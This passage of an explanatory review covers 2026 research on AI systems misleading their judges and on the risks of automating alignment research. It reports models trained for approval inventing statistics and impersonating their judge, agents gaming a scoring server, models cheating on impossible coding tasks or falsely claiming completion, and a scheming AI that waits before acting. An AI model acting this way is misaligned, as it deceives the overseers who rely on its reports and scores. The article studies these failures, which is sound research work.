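The models invented evidence even before training, but it was sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical, and an argument could switch from defending one answer to defending the other. After training, the models stuck to one side, quoted selectively and made up plausible statistics. One program passed all four tests that a judge wrote for it, and the judge was certain it was correct, but it passed only 27% of the full set of tests. The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read, so judges relied more on their own tests, which the programs tended to pass.

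Wen and colleagues also tested a detector that checks a model's internal activity for signs of deception. It worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but did little better than guessing on their own model. A company that built its defences to catch scheming models might therefore miss this kind of failure.

### How training selects the errors that judges miss

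In each round of training, a model produces several answers and a judge scores them. If the judge catches a mistake, the answer gets a low score and that kind of mistake becomes rarer. But a wrong answer that the judge accepts gets as high a score as a right one, so training doesn't remove that kind of mistake. After many rounds, the remaining mistakes are mostly ones the judge can't see, even if the model has no plan to deceive anyone.

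Suppose a model gives 100 answers, of which 50 are right, and the judge accepts 90% of the right ones and 20% of the wrong ones. The judge then accepts 45 right answers and 10 wrong ones, so 18% of the accepted answers are wrong. Now suppose training raises the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts from 20% to 44%, about the same rise as in the reading task, while the model's accuracy stays the same. The judge still accepts 45 right answers but now accepts 22 wrong ones, so 33% of the accepted answers are wrong. The number of accepted answers has risen from 55 to 67, so a developer who saw only that number would think the model had improved.

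The judge can accept more wrong answers without getting worse at spotting any given mistake, if training makes more of the mistakes subtle. Suppose the judge accepts 5% of obvious mistakes and 80% of subtle ones. If the 50 wrong answers consist of 40 obvious and 10 subtle mistakes, the judge accepts 2 + 8 = 10 of them. If training changes the mixture to 24 obvious and 26 subtle, the judge accepts 1.2 + 20.8 = 22.

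A single persistent error can send training in the wrong direction. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an automatic system that rewrote an agent's instructions to raise its score. One wrong label made the agent's correct reports of missing tax clauses look like mistakes, so the system deleted the tax rules from the instructions. This raised the score but made the agent worse at its job.

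Random errors in scoring do less damage because they tend to even out over many attempts. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, cites work in which random errors in up to 15% of scores caused little loss. Zhang then tested persistent errors by training coding models with weak tests that accept the same wrong programs every time. On new problems, these models did only 0.2 percentage points worse than models trained with far more thorough tests. The wrong programs that the weak tests accepted did not become more common during training, and the models had produced the same kinds before training began. The models were tiny and the training was short, so the result may not hold at a larger scale, but it shows that a model won't always exploit a judge's consistent errors.

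### A replication that failed

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, were trying to build on the experiment when they became suspicious because their trained models chose the same answer letter about 98% of the time. They found that the original code had cut each text in the reading task to roughly a tenth of its average length. They checked the shortened texts with GPT-4o, which judged that nearly nine in ten no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model was never given the text at all, so it couldn't score answers by whether they were correct. Since the model in training usually couldn't find the right answer either, training could only make it more persuasive.

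Chandna and colleagues repeated the Chatbot Arena version of the task, giving both the model and its judge the full text. They also used a newer model and had it reason before answering. Its accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, with no sign of reward hacking. When they brought back the shortened texts but kept the other changes, the model learned little, though its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. The original result therefore seems fragile even in conditions that favour it.

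Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the study with human judges or retrain the programming model. That model's training also had flaws, since about a third of the problem descriptions were cut short and a length limit may have encouraged dense code. But they would be somewhat surprised if these flaws explained most of the programming result.

In a reply in the LessWrong version of the critique, the original team defended the weak judge as a deliberate choice, because people with little time can't check a long document either. They added that shortened texts are common in training outside the largest companies. The critics have the stronger case against calling this a "standard" training process, as the original paper did, especially since the paper never mentioned that the reward model could not see the text. But the reply is right that judges of hard-to-check tasks often lack the information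 they need. The reading result is best taken as evidence of what can happen when a model can't easily be right and its judge can't tell. It provides little evidence of how often that happens in ordinary training.

### A stronger model with a weaker judge

A newer experiment at Google DeepMind avoided the missing-text problem. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style mathematics problems. The judge, a weaker model called Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, saw each problem and the whole visible solution. The researchers knew the right answers but used them only for measurement.

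Accuracy peaked at about 73% and then fell, while the reward kept rising. The model had learned to add comments impersonating the judge to its solutions, and about 90% of solutions contained them by the time training was 30% complete. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial, even though the judge never changed. The researchers needed the correct answers to know when to stop training.

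A human judge would probably not fall for a fake verdict in the middle of a proof. But AI judges are much cheaper than people, and Kenton and colleagues think it would be natural for developers to use each generation of models to judge the next. In *OSReward* (2026), a test of AI judges on computer tasks, 88% of the judges' errors on one set of tasks were false passes. The rate of false passes rose from 20% to 37% on tasks of more than 16 steps, because the last five screenshots could not show whether the agent had completed everything.

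Real improvement can also hide the problem. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) cites an experiment in which training against a learned reward model raised a robot's success rate by 10.2 percentage points, but also raised its rate of handling the wrong object by 10.9 points. Training on the simulator's record of success did not significantly increase wrong-object failures.

### Training methods that reduce the effect

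Kenton and colleagues' remedy was debate, in which a critic tries to convince the judge that a solution is wrong. The same model learned to play both parts. Peak accuracy rose from 72.6% to 74.7%, compared with 77.3% for training on the right answers. More usefully, accuracy stayed near its peak as training continued, because the judge remained about as reliable as before.

However, the critic can learn to fool the judge too. In early trials it wrote long critiques and won almost every debate, so the researchers limited its critiques to 50 to 150 words. When they made the judge weaker, the critic invented quotations and easily swayed the judge, although letting the first model reply helped. Kenton and colleagues think that without such limits, debate training will probably teach models to exploit the judge. They also mention a study by Wells and colleagues in which accuracy rose but the critic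 misled the judge with spurious objections. Two simpler remedies failed, as showing the judge two solutions at once sped up the reward hacking and making the model write numbered steps lowered its peak accuracy.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) tested telling the model during training how easily its judge could be swayed, then telling it in use that the judge was strict. The task was one-digit sums, with a reward that favoured agreeing with the user. The model agreed with wrong answers 21.6% of the time, compared with 47.9% after ordinary training. However, three of the nine runs showed no real improvement. The method also depends on developers knowing how unreliable their judges are, which may be possible for known biases, such as people's liking for agreement, but not for undiscovered ones.

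### Why a second reviewer may add little

Adding a second reviewer works well if the reviewers make independent mistakes. In the worked example, suppose developers use an answer only if two equally good reviewers both accept it. If their errors are independent, both will accept 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the right answers and 0.44 × 0.44 = 19% of the wrong ones. If the reviewers have the same beliefs, the second will accept whatever the first accepted.

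| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Share of accepted answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer, before training | 45 | 10 | 18% |
| One reviewer, after training | 45 | 22 | 33% |
| Two reviewers with independent errors, after training | 40.5 | 9.7 | 19% |
| Two reviewers with the same beliefs, after training | 45 | 22 | 33% |

If two reviewers both take a precise statistic as a sign of careful work, an invented one will mislead them both. Training makes this worse, because the wrong answers that reach the second reviewer mostly exploit such beliefs. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) points out that averaging the scores of more reviewers doesn't solve this, because the errors they all share remain.

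Different AI models share many errors. *Tampered ML* (2026) tested whether models could recognise the sounder of two machine learning studies when one contained a planted flaw. Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 all failed on 290 of 1,858 comparisons. At their average accuracy, independent errors would have produced only about 53 such cases. Some of the comparisons were faulty, and human reviewers confirmed only 66% of those they checked among the 290. But even if a third of the 290 don't count, about 190 remain, far more than chance would explain.

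A much stronger judge has an advantage, but it shrinks as the model under review improves. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro compared answers revised with user feedback to answers revised without it. It preferred the version with feedback 80.8% of the time when a small model had revised the answers, but only 54.6% of the time when Gemini 3 Flash had. Gemini 3.1 Pro also had trouble noticing the problems that Flash had failed to fix.

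### Experts with time and tools

Wen and colleagues' percentages should not carry over directly to experts. The answer key for the reading task came from groups of three to five people with no time limit, so patient readers could tell right answers from wrong ones. Someone with the full set of tests would also have caught the faulty programs.

More time doesn't always help people who lack expertise. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, gave 106 people questions on law, surgery and the invented language Lojban. Participants saw GPT-4's answer, which was right 75% of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes researching each question online. Their final answers were right about 74% of the time, no better than if they had accepted every answer from GPT-4. Searching online also made them more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers, partly because when they found no contrary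 evidence, they took that as support. Recchia and colleagues note that experts might not show such a strong bias.

Experts can miss errors too. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, showed education experts student work with a deliberately wrong mark. Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* reports that the more than 1,300 teachers in the study were less likely to correct an unfairly harsh mark if they thought AI had given it. AI help also doesn't always make experts better checkers. Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026), in *AI-assisted teams outperform AI-led teams but not human-only teams*, found that AI-assisted teams had no advantage over unaided people in assessing whether social science research could be reproduced.

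Expert time is also too expensive to supply the millions of scores that training needs, so the training signal will usually come from hurried people or automatic judges. Hurried people can be very unreliable. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) secretly swapped people's choices between two texts, and they failed to notice 91% of the swaps. Experts are more useful as a separate check after training, but only if they look for things the reward didn't measure. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, the trained model's programs passed tests that judges had written from scratch, because those tests resembled the ones used as the reward. An expert who ran a much larger set of tests would have caught the bad programs, but experts in alignment research may have no such tests to run.

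## The argument that automated alignment research could approve a dangerous AI

Alignment research is the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend and checking whether they do. AI companies already use AI for some of this work and plan to use it for much more, because AI far more capable than people may arrive before human researchers know how to make it safe. If the AI's research is convincing but wrong, a company could deploy a dangerous system even though no human or AI intended to deceive the company.

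### Slop and the team's favourite ideas

In January 2025 the alignment researcher John Wentworth argued that the main danger from the first AI systems able to transform research is slop, not scheming. Such systems would be roughly as capable as people and probably wouldn't destroy humanity themselves, but the superintelligence that came later might. Nobody knows how to align superintelligence, so the usual hope is that the earlier systems will work out how.

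In the story Wentworth considers most typical, a company's safety team asks its AI to solve this problem and gets slop that looks fine at first glance. The team can't test the answer on a superintelligence without risking everyone's lives, and all their experience is with weaker systems. They conclude that the problem is solved, the company goes ahead, and nobody finds the mistake until it is too late to correct.

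In a sycophantic variant, the AI comes up with clever arguments that a research team's favourite ideas will work. Suppose a team has spent three years on a method for reading an AI's intentions from its internal activity, and asks an AI whether the method would still work on a much more capable system. An AI that had learned to please its users might give five good reasons to expect success and omit a flaw that would make the method fail. Asking the AI to attack its own answer may not help, because finding an argument that satisfies these researchers is easier than solving the problem. A test showing that the AI isn't scheming wouldn't show that its answer is right either, since an AI with no hidden aims can still be wrong.

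Wentworth was criticising AI control, a field that looks for ways to use AI systems safely even if they are scheming. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation that has done much of this work, replied that Wentworth had described the field's limits fairly, but did not accept that control should therefore get less than, say, 20% of AI safety effort. If early systems do scheme, they might escape or sabotage safety research on a large scale, and he thought preventing that was clearly worthwhile.

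Neither offered much evidence about how much of the risk comes from scheming and how much from slop, and Shlegeris said he had not justified a detailed estimate. Their positions are more compatible than the argument suggests. A company will not get good safety research if its AI is sabotaging the work, and it may still get slop after ruling out sabotage.

### How each AI would help to assess the next

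Four researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, give the fullest version of the argument in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026). They assume that the AI systems doing the research are not scheming, and examine what could still go wrong.

In this argument, AI development is a series of agents, each more capable than the last. People first satisfy themselves that Agent 0 is not a schemer. Many copies of Agent 0 then work with human researchers to study Agent 1 and produce a safety assessment, here an estimate of the probability that Agent 1 is scheming. If the estimate is low enough, the company deploys Agent 1, which helps to assess Agent 2, and so on up to superintelligence. The hope is that each step will be small enough for the existing agents to manage.

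Bowkis and colleagues are concerned with cases in which the company wrongly believes it has aligned the next agent. The plan could also fail because the agents and their human colleagues found no way to align that agent, but the company would then at least know that it had no solution.

At first, people would make most of the important judgements, while agents wrote code and ran experiments. But even this work involves some judgement. An agent that tests a model for bad behaviour has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to set up a realistic situation, and how to interpret an ambiguous response. Later, agents would also propose new lines of research, invent ways of measuring alignment and write the safety assessments. Human researchers would then be much like a funding body that reads reports from the scientists it supports.

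### Measuring alignment with stand-ins

A company can't safely find out whether its new AI would do serious harm by giving it the chance, so researchers measure other things that they hope predict good behaviour. They can test whether the AI answers honestly, experiment on weaker models deliberately trained to misbehave, or look for signs of deception in the AI's internal activity. Somebody must then judge what the results imply about how a more capable system would behave in a real situation.

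This is a hard-to-check task, meaning that it has no clear test of success and that human judgement on it is unreliable in systematic ways. The unreliability matters as much as the lack of a clear test. For example, nobody can write down exact rules for recognising a bus in a photograph, but people do it so well that they can easily teach a machine.

Scientists have often been bad at harder judgements. In an example from Bowkis and colleagues, most nineteenth-century physicists accepted, on poor evidence, that light travelled through a substance called the aether. It took Michelson and Morley's experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of special relativity in 1905 to change their minds. Physicists corrected this mistake because they could keep testing their ideas. Psychology, where hypotheses are harder to confirm, has been less successful at correcting its mistakes.

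Agents that learn such judgements from human ratings will also learn the raters' systematic mistakes, and reviewers who share the raters' beliefs will probably miss those mistakes. The problem would get worse once agents invented their own measures. If an agent designed a flawed test of honesty and other agents spent a year improving models' scores on it, the flaw would affect all their results.

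### Why AI's errors may be harder to spot

Human research also contains many errors, so the argument is stronger if AI's errors are harder to find than human ones. One reason to expect this is that training on human approval tends to leave the errors that judges miss, as it did in the experiment by Wen and colleagues.

AI may also make mistakes that a person would not make, so a reviewer would not think to look for them. For example, an agent might save a secret test as "scheming_test.py", where the model being tested could see the name and know to behave well. A model can sometimes tell who or what wrote a text from very slight clues, so it might recognise a test from a detail that no reviewer would think to check.

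Agents could also produce far more papers than people have time to read carefully, and a safety assessment based on thousands of papers could contain many hidden connections between them. Copies of one model have the same training, so they are likely to make the same mistakes. The solution to aligning a superintelligence might even depend on concepts that people can't understand, so that no human reviewer could find an error in it.

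Some of these reasons are better than others. Several experiments support the point about training, although the effect of training varies greatly with the conditions. A revealing file name is easy to find once somebody has thought to check for one. Nobody knows whether the solution will be beyond human understanding, and the problem may not arise in the first few generations. AI also has advantages that Bowkis and colleagues say little about. An agent can record every step of its work, and another agent can repeat an experiment overnight, which human scientists rarely have the time or money to do.

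The paper cites developers' tests of two models from the spring of 2026 as evidence that AI research already contains many errors. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished 29% of the time. The developers could measure these rates only because they knew the tasks were impossible, and nobody can produce a similar figure for judgements about what an alignment experiment means.

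### Ten studies that share an assumption

A safety assessment can be wrong even if the individual studies contain no mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues ask readers to imagine ten papers, each giving some reason to think the next agent isn't scheming. Together they seem to show that the risk is low, but all ten may rely on the same theory of how AI systems behave. If that theory is wrong, all ten could be misleading.

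An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose that before the studies there is a 20% chance that the new AI is a schemer, which is odds of 1 to 4. Each study has a 90% chance of a favourable result if the AI is safe and a 45% chance if it is scheming. A favourable result is twice as likely from a safe AI, so it halves the odds that the AI is scheming. If all ten studies are favourable and independent, the odds fall to 1 to 4,096, a probability of about 0.02%.

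Now suppose there is a 20% chance that an assumption behind all ten studies is false. If it is, each study has a 90% chance of a favourable result whether or not the AI is scheming, so the studies provide no information. The chance that a scheming AI would get ten favourable results is then:

0.8 × 0.45¹⁰ + 0.2 × 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.070

For a safe AI the chance is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.349. The probability that the AI is scheming after ten favourable results is therefore:

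(0.2 × 0.070) ÷ (0.2 × 0.070 + 0.8 × 0.349) ≈ 4.8%

That is nearly 200 times the first estimate, although the ten results are exactly the same.

| Favourable studies | Chance of scheming if the studies are independent | Chance of scheming if they may share a false assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 11% | 13% |
| 5 | 0.8% | 5.3% |
| 10 | 0.02% | 4.8% |
| 20 | 0.00002% | 4.8% |

More studies of the same sort hardly help after the first five, because almost all the remaining risk comes from the chance that the assumption is false. Testing the assumption would help a lot. If researchers could reduce that chance from 20% to 2%, ten favourable studies would leave about a 0.5% chance of scheming.

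Banks made a similar mistake before the financial crisis of 2008. They combined thousands of mortgages into securities that looked safe because large numbers of borrowers seemed very unlikely to default together. But the estimates relied heavily on data from years when house prices mostly rose. When prices fell across the United States, borrowers defaulted together and many top-rated securities collapsed.

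The calculation is easy because the shared assumption and its probability of being false are given. Bowkis and colleagues expect researchers to know about some connections between their studies, such as a common technique, but not others. The connections could also change. For example, if a new agent learned to influence its own training, all the studies based on the assumption that it couldn't would become unreliable at the same time.

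Safety engineers use diagrams called Bayesian belief networks to map how pieces of evidence depend on one another. These may help with known dependencies. A company could also base its assessment on a few crucial studies, which would leave fewer dependencies to account for. But if an agent chose those studies, the company would be relying on the agent's judgement about which ones are crucial.

### How similar AI models' mistakes are

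Different models share many errors, as *Tampered ML* found, and the overlap may grow as models improve. A company that uses models from different developers to avoid shared errors may therefore still encounter them.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how similar models' mistakes are. They had to allow for the fact that good models agree often simply because they are often right. Their measure is:

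Similarity = (Observed agreement − Chance agreement) ÷ (1 − Chance agreement)

For example, two unrelated models that each get 90% of ten-option questions right will agree on about 81% of them by chance. If they actually agree on 91%, their similarity is about 0.5. Unrelated models score 0 and identical ones score 1. (The full version also takes account of how likely each model thought each answer was.)

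The team applied this to 130 models on two sets of difficult multiple-choice questions, comparing each model with others of similar accuracy from different developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Question difficulty didn't seem to be the main reason, because similarity was only slightly higher on hard questions.

When nine models marked the answers of 39 others without an answer key, they also gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. A large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct but only 67% of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%).

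Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found much the same in a larger set of more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, but more accurate models also shared more errors after the team controlled for company.

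Copies of a single model are more alike still. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten copies of a model forecast the answers to 50 questions, and their errors had a correlation of about 0.68. A standard formula gives the number of independent forecasters that such a group is worth, where N is the number of copies and r is the correlation:

N ÷ (1 + (N − 1) × r) = 10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.68) ≈ 1.4

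With the same correlation, a million copies would be worth about 1.5 forecasters. The ten copies together were right 67.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% for one copy alone.

Some of these figures probably exaggerate how much the models have in common. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. But an unexpected event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction, so their errors will be correlated even if they work independently. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) notes that two models taking an exam will agree more often than a simple calculation predicts if both answer the easy questions correctly and fail the hard ones, even if neither has influenced the other.

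Whatever the reason, safety researchers cannot catch errors on the hardest questions by using several models if every available model fails on those questions. A bigger limitation is that all these results come from exams and forecasts. Goel's and Kim's teams also tested models from 2025 or earlier. Nobody has measured how similar the newest models' mistakes are when they judge alignment research.

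A different model can still be a useful reviewer, though it can miss many errors. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and writing that a Claude model had produced. Two reviews by the same Claude model found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. The study was small, and GPT-5.4 may have been a better reviewer, since pairing it with Claude was not significantly better than using GPT-5.4 twice.

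### When researchers find the mistake too late

In most research, an undetected error eventually causes something to go wrong, and people learn from it. If researchers misjudge a new way of making AI more capable, the training run fails and they try again. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* suggests that alignment research may lack tasks where people can safely learn from the outcome, which could make it harder to automate than capabilities research. If an overconfident safety assessment leads a company to deploy a scheming AI, the first clear sign of the error may be a disaster.

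The risk also adds up over generations. Suppose each new agent has a 5% chance of being a schemer that the company wrongly approves. If the chances are independent, the chance of at least one wrongful approval in ten generations is:

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

To keep the total at around 5%, the company would have to reduce the risk to about 0.5% per generation.

The chance of at least one failure would be less than 40% if the same false assumption caused most of the failures, because they would tend to happen together. It could be more than 40% if the risk per generation rose as agents became harder to understand. A single wrongful approval could also make all later assessments unreliable, because the scheming agent would be helping to write them.

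A deployed schemer might not cause a catastrophe. A company can limit a new agent's access, monitor it and withdraw it if something looks wrong. These precautions work best against an AI that misbehaves early, but a competent schemer would have a reason to wait.

Researchers also might not be so easily convinced. People who see a lot of slop learn to trust AI's work less. If they know that many AI-written papers are bad but not which ones, they may largely ignore them all. Automated research would then waste a lot of effort without making anybody overconfident. This seems likely at a careful company, and AI would then help safety research much less than people hope.

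But general distrust doesn't correct the error in the worked example. Suppose reviewers gave each study half its proper weight, so that two favourable results halved the odds of scheming. Ten favourable studies would still bring their estimate down to 0.8%, about a sixth of the true figure of 4.8%. With twenty such studies at the same reduced weight, their estimate would be back at 0.02%. A company under pressure from its competitors might not discount the evidence even that much.

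### Experiments and proofs first

Joe Carlsmith, who set out the six-premise argument about power-seeking, is more hopeful. He argues in his April 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?* that people have "a real shot" at building AI that can safely do alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. That should be easier than aligning a superintelligence, and would make the harder task much faster.

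The argument depends on how people check different sorts of research. In some work, a score measures progress. Much of biology and physics has no single score, but scientists can test their ideas by experiment, and mathematicians can check proofs. People have a good record in these fields, but a much worse one in philosophy or in predicting the distant future, where they can do little except think and argue. Alignment research includes work of each sort, and Carlsmith worries most about the part that resembles philosophy.

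The plan is therefore to automate the research that people can check by experiment or formal proof, and then use it to find better ways of checking the rest. Automated researchers could run huge numbers of experiments on how to supervise other AI systems, read their internal activity and detect scheming. They could also study whether good behaviour carries over from easy tasks to harder ones. Suppose people can mark physics problems at levels 1 and 2 but not at level 3. Training a model on level 1 and testing it on level 2 would give some evidence about how a model trained on level 2 would do on level 3.

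Commercial pressure should help too. Companies want AI that can develop drugs and devise business strategies, and that work is also hard to check. If flattery and reward hacking make AI worse at these jobs, companies will spend heavily to prevent them. But as Carlsmith points out, the solutions may come too late if companies automate AI development before other sciences.

This plan seems much safer than asking an AI for a complete solution and trying to judge the answer. It would also catch many of the errors that concern Bowkis and colleagues, since an experiment's results can contradict a reviewer's beliefs. However, researchers can misunderstand an experiment even if it gives the same result every time. If a test of honesty actually measures whether a model has detected that it is being tested, repeating the test will make researchers more confident in the wrong conclusion.

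Carlsmith accepts that a safety assessment is partly conceptual, because someone has to combine many different results into one estimate of the risk. He is cautiously optimistic that the first expert-level AI researchers won't require major new conceptual ideas, so people could do most of the conceptual work themselves. Bowkis and colleagues consider combining the evidence one of the most dangerous steps. In the worked example, only this step goes wrong, and good experiments would have prevented the mistake only if one of them had tested the shared assumption.

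The plan also takes time. Carlsmith stresses that companies would have to put enough people and computing power into safety research and hold back the development of more capable AI during that research. A company that automated the easily checked research but used it mainly to develop AI faster would gain little safety.

### Remedies for judgements that are hard to check

Bowkis and colleagues conclude that agents must learn to make hard-to-check judgements reliably before a mistake could be disastrous. Since training on people's ratings won't achieve this, they consider two main alternatives and find neither complete.

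One approach is to train agents on an easier task and hope the skill carries over. Researchers might want an agent that can design an experiment to reveal whether a model is honest. They can't easily grade its designs, but they can train it to predict the results of existing honesty tests and grade those predictions. An agent that got very good at this might have learned what makes models honest, or only how models behave in those particular tests. If the tests don't measure honesty properly, the agent's skill at predicting them won't reveal that. To find out whether the training had worked, researchers would have to judge the agent's designs, which they can't easily do.

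The weaker supervisor in such training may also have less to teach as models become more alike. In an experiment with 12 pairs of models, Goel and colleagues found that a stronger model gained more from a weaker one's labels when the two made different mistakes.

The other alternative is to help people judge the work, usually by breaking it into smaller questions. Decomposition does this directly. Debate, which Kenton and colleagues tested on mathematics problems, can narrow a disagreement to one point for a human judge to decide.

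In alignment research, however, some of the smaller questions would still be hard to judge. For example, experts could disagree for years about how much an experiment on a weak, deliberately misbehaving model reveals about whether the next agent is scheming. Carlsmith compares this to asking a large team of people hired online for small tasks to assess new work in string theory. They would probably struggle, even if somebody divided the work into parts and let them listen to AI systems debate it. Smaller questions are still useful if they are easier than the original one, but nobody knows how often they are.

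Combining the answers is harder still. The original form of debate treats a claim as a chain of logical steps, so a judge who finds one false step can reject the whole chain. A safety assessment is instead a collection of probabilities that depend on one another. In the worked example, ten separate debates might correctly conclude that each study was carefully done and favourable, but combining the results as though they were independent would still give 0.02%. Existing methods have no good way to correct for this dependence.

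Bowkis and colleagues propose several ways to narrow these gaps in current methods. Researchers could give an agent the notes from a real project that finished after the agent's training data ended, and see whether it reaches the right conclusions. They could ask it to forecast groups of related events, to test whether it accounts for the connections between them. One team could hide errors in a collection of research papers while another team tried to find them with AI's help.

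Another proposal is to have an agent condense a large body of research into a few new studies. A second agent would then try to predict the original findings from those studies alone, and its success would show how much information the new studies preserved. People would have less to read and fewer connections to understand.

All of these tests need problems with known answers. They could show that an agent judges research poorly, which would be a good reason not to rely on it. A good result would be harder to interpret, because researchers would still have to decide whether an agent that did well on finished projects would also do well on a system more capable than any they had studied.

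## How AI systems performed as alignment researchers in 2026

Carlsmith's plan begins with research that people can check by experiment, and in 2026 AI systems did some of it well. In two Anthropic studies, teams of Claude agents invented and tested their own methods for training other models and scored higher than human researchers. AI systems did much worse in other studies, where they had to judge research proposals or answer open-ended questions.

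### A weak teacher and a strong student

In April, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave nine Claude agents a problem called weak-to-strong supervision, which is how to train a strong model when the only teacher available is a weaker one. It stands in for the problem of people supervising AI that is smarter than they are. (Jiaxin Wen also led the earlier experiment in which training for approval taught models to mislead their judges.)

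The teacher was a small Qwen model and the student was a Qwen model about eight times larger. In the main task, the student had to pick the better of two chatbot answers, and it learned from the teacher's choices, many of which were wrong. The researchers measured how much of the gap between teacher and student a training method recovered:

Gap recovered = (Student's score − Teacher's score) ÷ (Best score − Teacher's score)

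The best score is the student's score when it trains on correct answers. For example, if the teacher scores 60% and the best score is 80%, a student that scores 75% has recovered 15 of the 20 percentage points, or 75% of the gap.

Two of the authors spent seven days tuning four published methods and recovered 23%. The agents, running on Claude Opus 4.6, recovered 97% in five days. They worked a total of 800 hours and cost about $18,000.

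Each agent had its own workspace but shared results and code with the others. The researchers gave each one a different, deliberately vague direction to start from. Without those directions, the agents soon settled on a few similar ideas and made much less progress. Following a fixed sequence of steps also held them back, because they couldn't try a small experiment before committing to a large one.

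Many of their methods were ways of guessing which of the teacher's labels were right. One, which recovered 75% of the gap, was based on how the strong model internally grouped similar examples. A label was more likely to be right if the teacher had given the same label to neighbouring examples, so the method trained the student only on the half of the examples whose labels best matched their neighbours' labels.

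The comparison with people favors the agents, because the two authors tuned old methods while the agents were free to invent new ones and worked far more hours. But an agent-hour cost only $22, so a company could easily afford the extra hours.

### How the agents gamed the score

The gains carried over to other tasks unevenly. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method recovered 94% of the gap in mathematics and 47% in coding, which was twice the human result. The second-best method recovered 75% in mathematics but made coding worse. The team tried only one of the agents' leading ideas on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training system, and the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. They suspect that they applied the idea too crudely.

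The agents also cheated. They couldn't see the correct answers to the test, but they could send predictions to a server as often as they liked and get a score. Some changed a single prediction and watched whether the score went up, which revealed the correct answer. Others trained many copies of a model from different random starting points and kept the one that happened to score highest. In mathematics, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so it ignored the teacher and told the student to choose that answer. In coding, where the student was supposed to predict whether a program worked, agents ran the program instead.

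Wen and colleagues had worked hard to make the tasks resistant to cheating, yet they predicted none of these tricks. When they blocked some, the agents found others. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was very strict, at around ten over hundreds of hours of work.

Anthropic disqualified the cheating it found. The main result is probably real, because the best method also worked on two tasks that the agents had not used to develop it. But the 97% may be somewhat too high, since the agents could keep adjusting their methods to the test that produced the figure.

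### Ten failures in small models

In the broader August study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner asked agents to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small, openly available models. Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each behaviour for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed a training method, tried it for about 30 minutes on one chip, checked the score and began again.

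Each failure had three to five tests. The score for a test was the share of the gap to perfect behaviour that training closed, so a model that went from 40% to 70% scored 50%. The researchers combined the scores with a geometric mean, which multiplies them together and takes a root, so a method had to improve behaviour on every test to do well. A method that closed 80% of the gap on two tests and none on a third would score 0, whereas an ordinary average would give it 53%.

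| Failure | Share of the gap closed by the best method |
|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 96% |
| Deception | 82% |
| Following instructions hidden in data | 79% |
| Helping with harmful requests in disguise | 67% |
| Social bias | 60% |
| Privacy violations | 57% |
| Power-seeking | 41% |
| Claims that a source does not support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | 39% |
| Sycophancy | 26% |

Sycophancy improved least, although Chen and colleagues' agents tried 221 methods on it, more than on any other failure. Each problem is also defined narrowly. "Deception", for instance, means making a false statement under pressure when the model's other answers show that it has the correct information.

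The team took more precautions against cheating than in April. The agents never saw the test questions, and the researchers kept one extra test secret for each failure. A Claude monitor read every method's code before the code ran, and rejected any method that used test data or copied the behaviour of a stronger model. Agents had to describe a method in a short paper before they saw its results, so they couldn't make up a justification afterwards.

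For every failure, the top-scoring method also improved behaviour on the secret test, and the methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. They nearly always helped in conversations with Petri, an automated auditing tool that generates new situations to provoke bad behaviour.

However, the methods also made the models worse at following ordinary instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 percentage points in five of them. A check meant to reject methods that damaged a model's abilities used so few questions that it could only detect drops of more than about 11 to 13 points.

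### The comparison with 28 researchers

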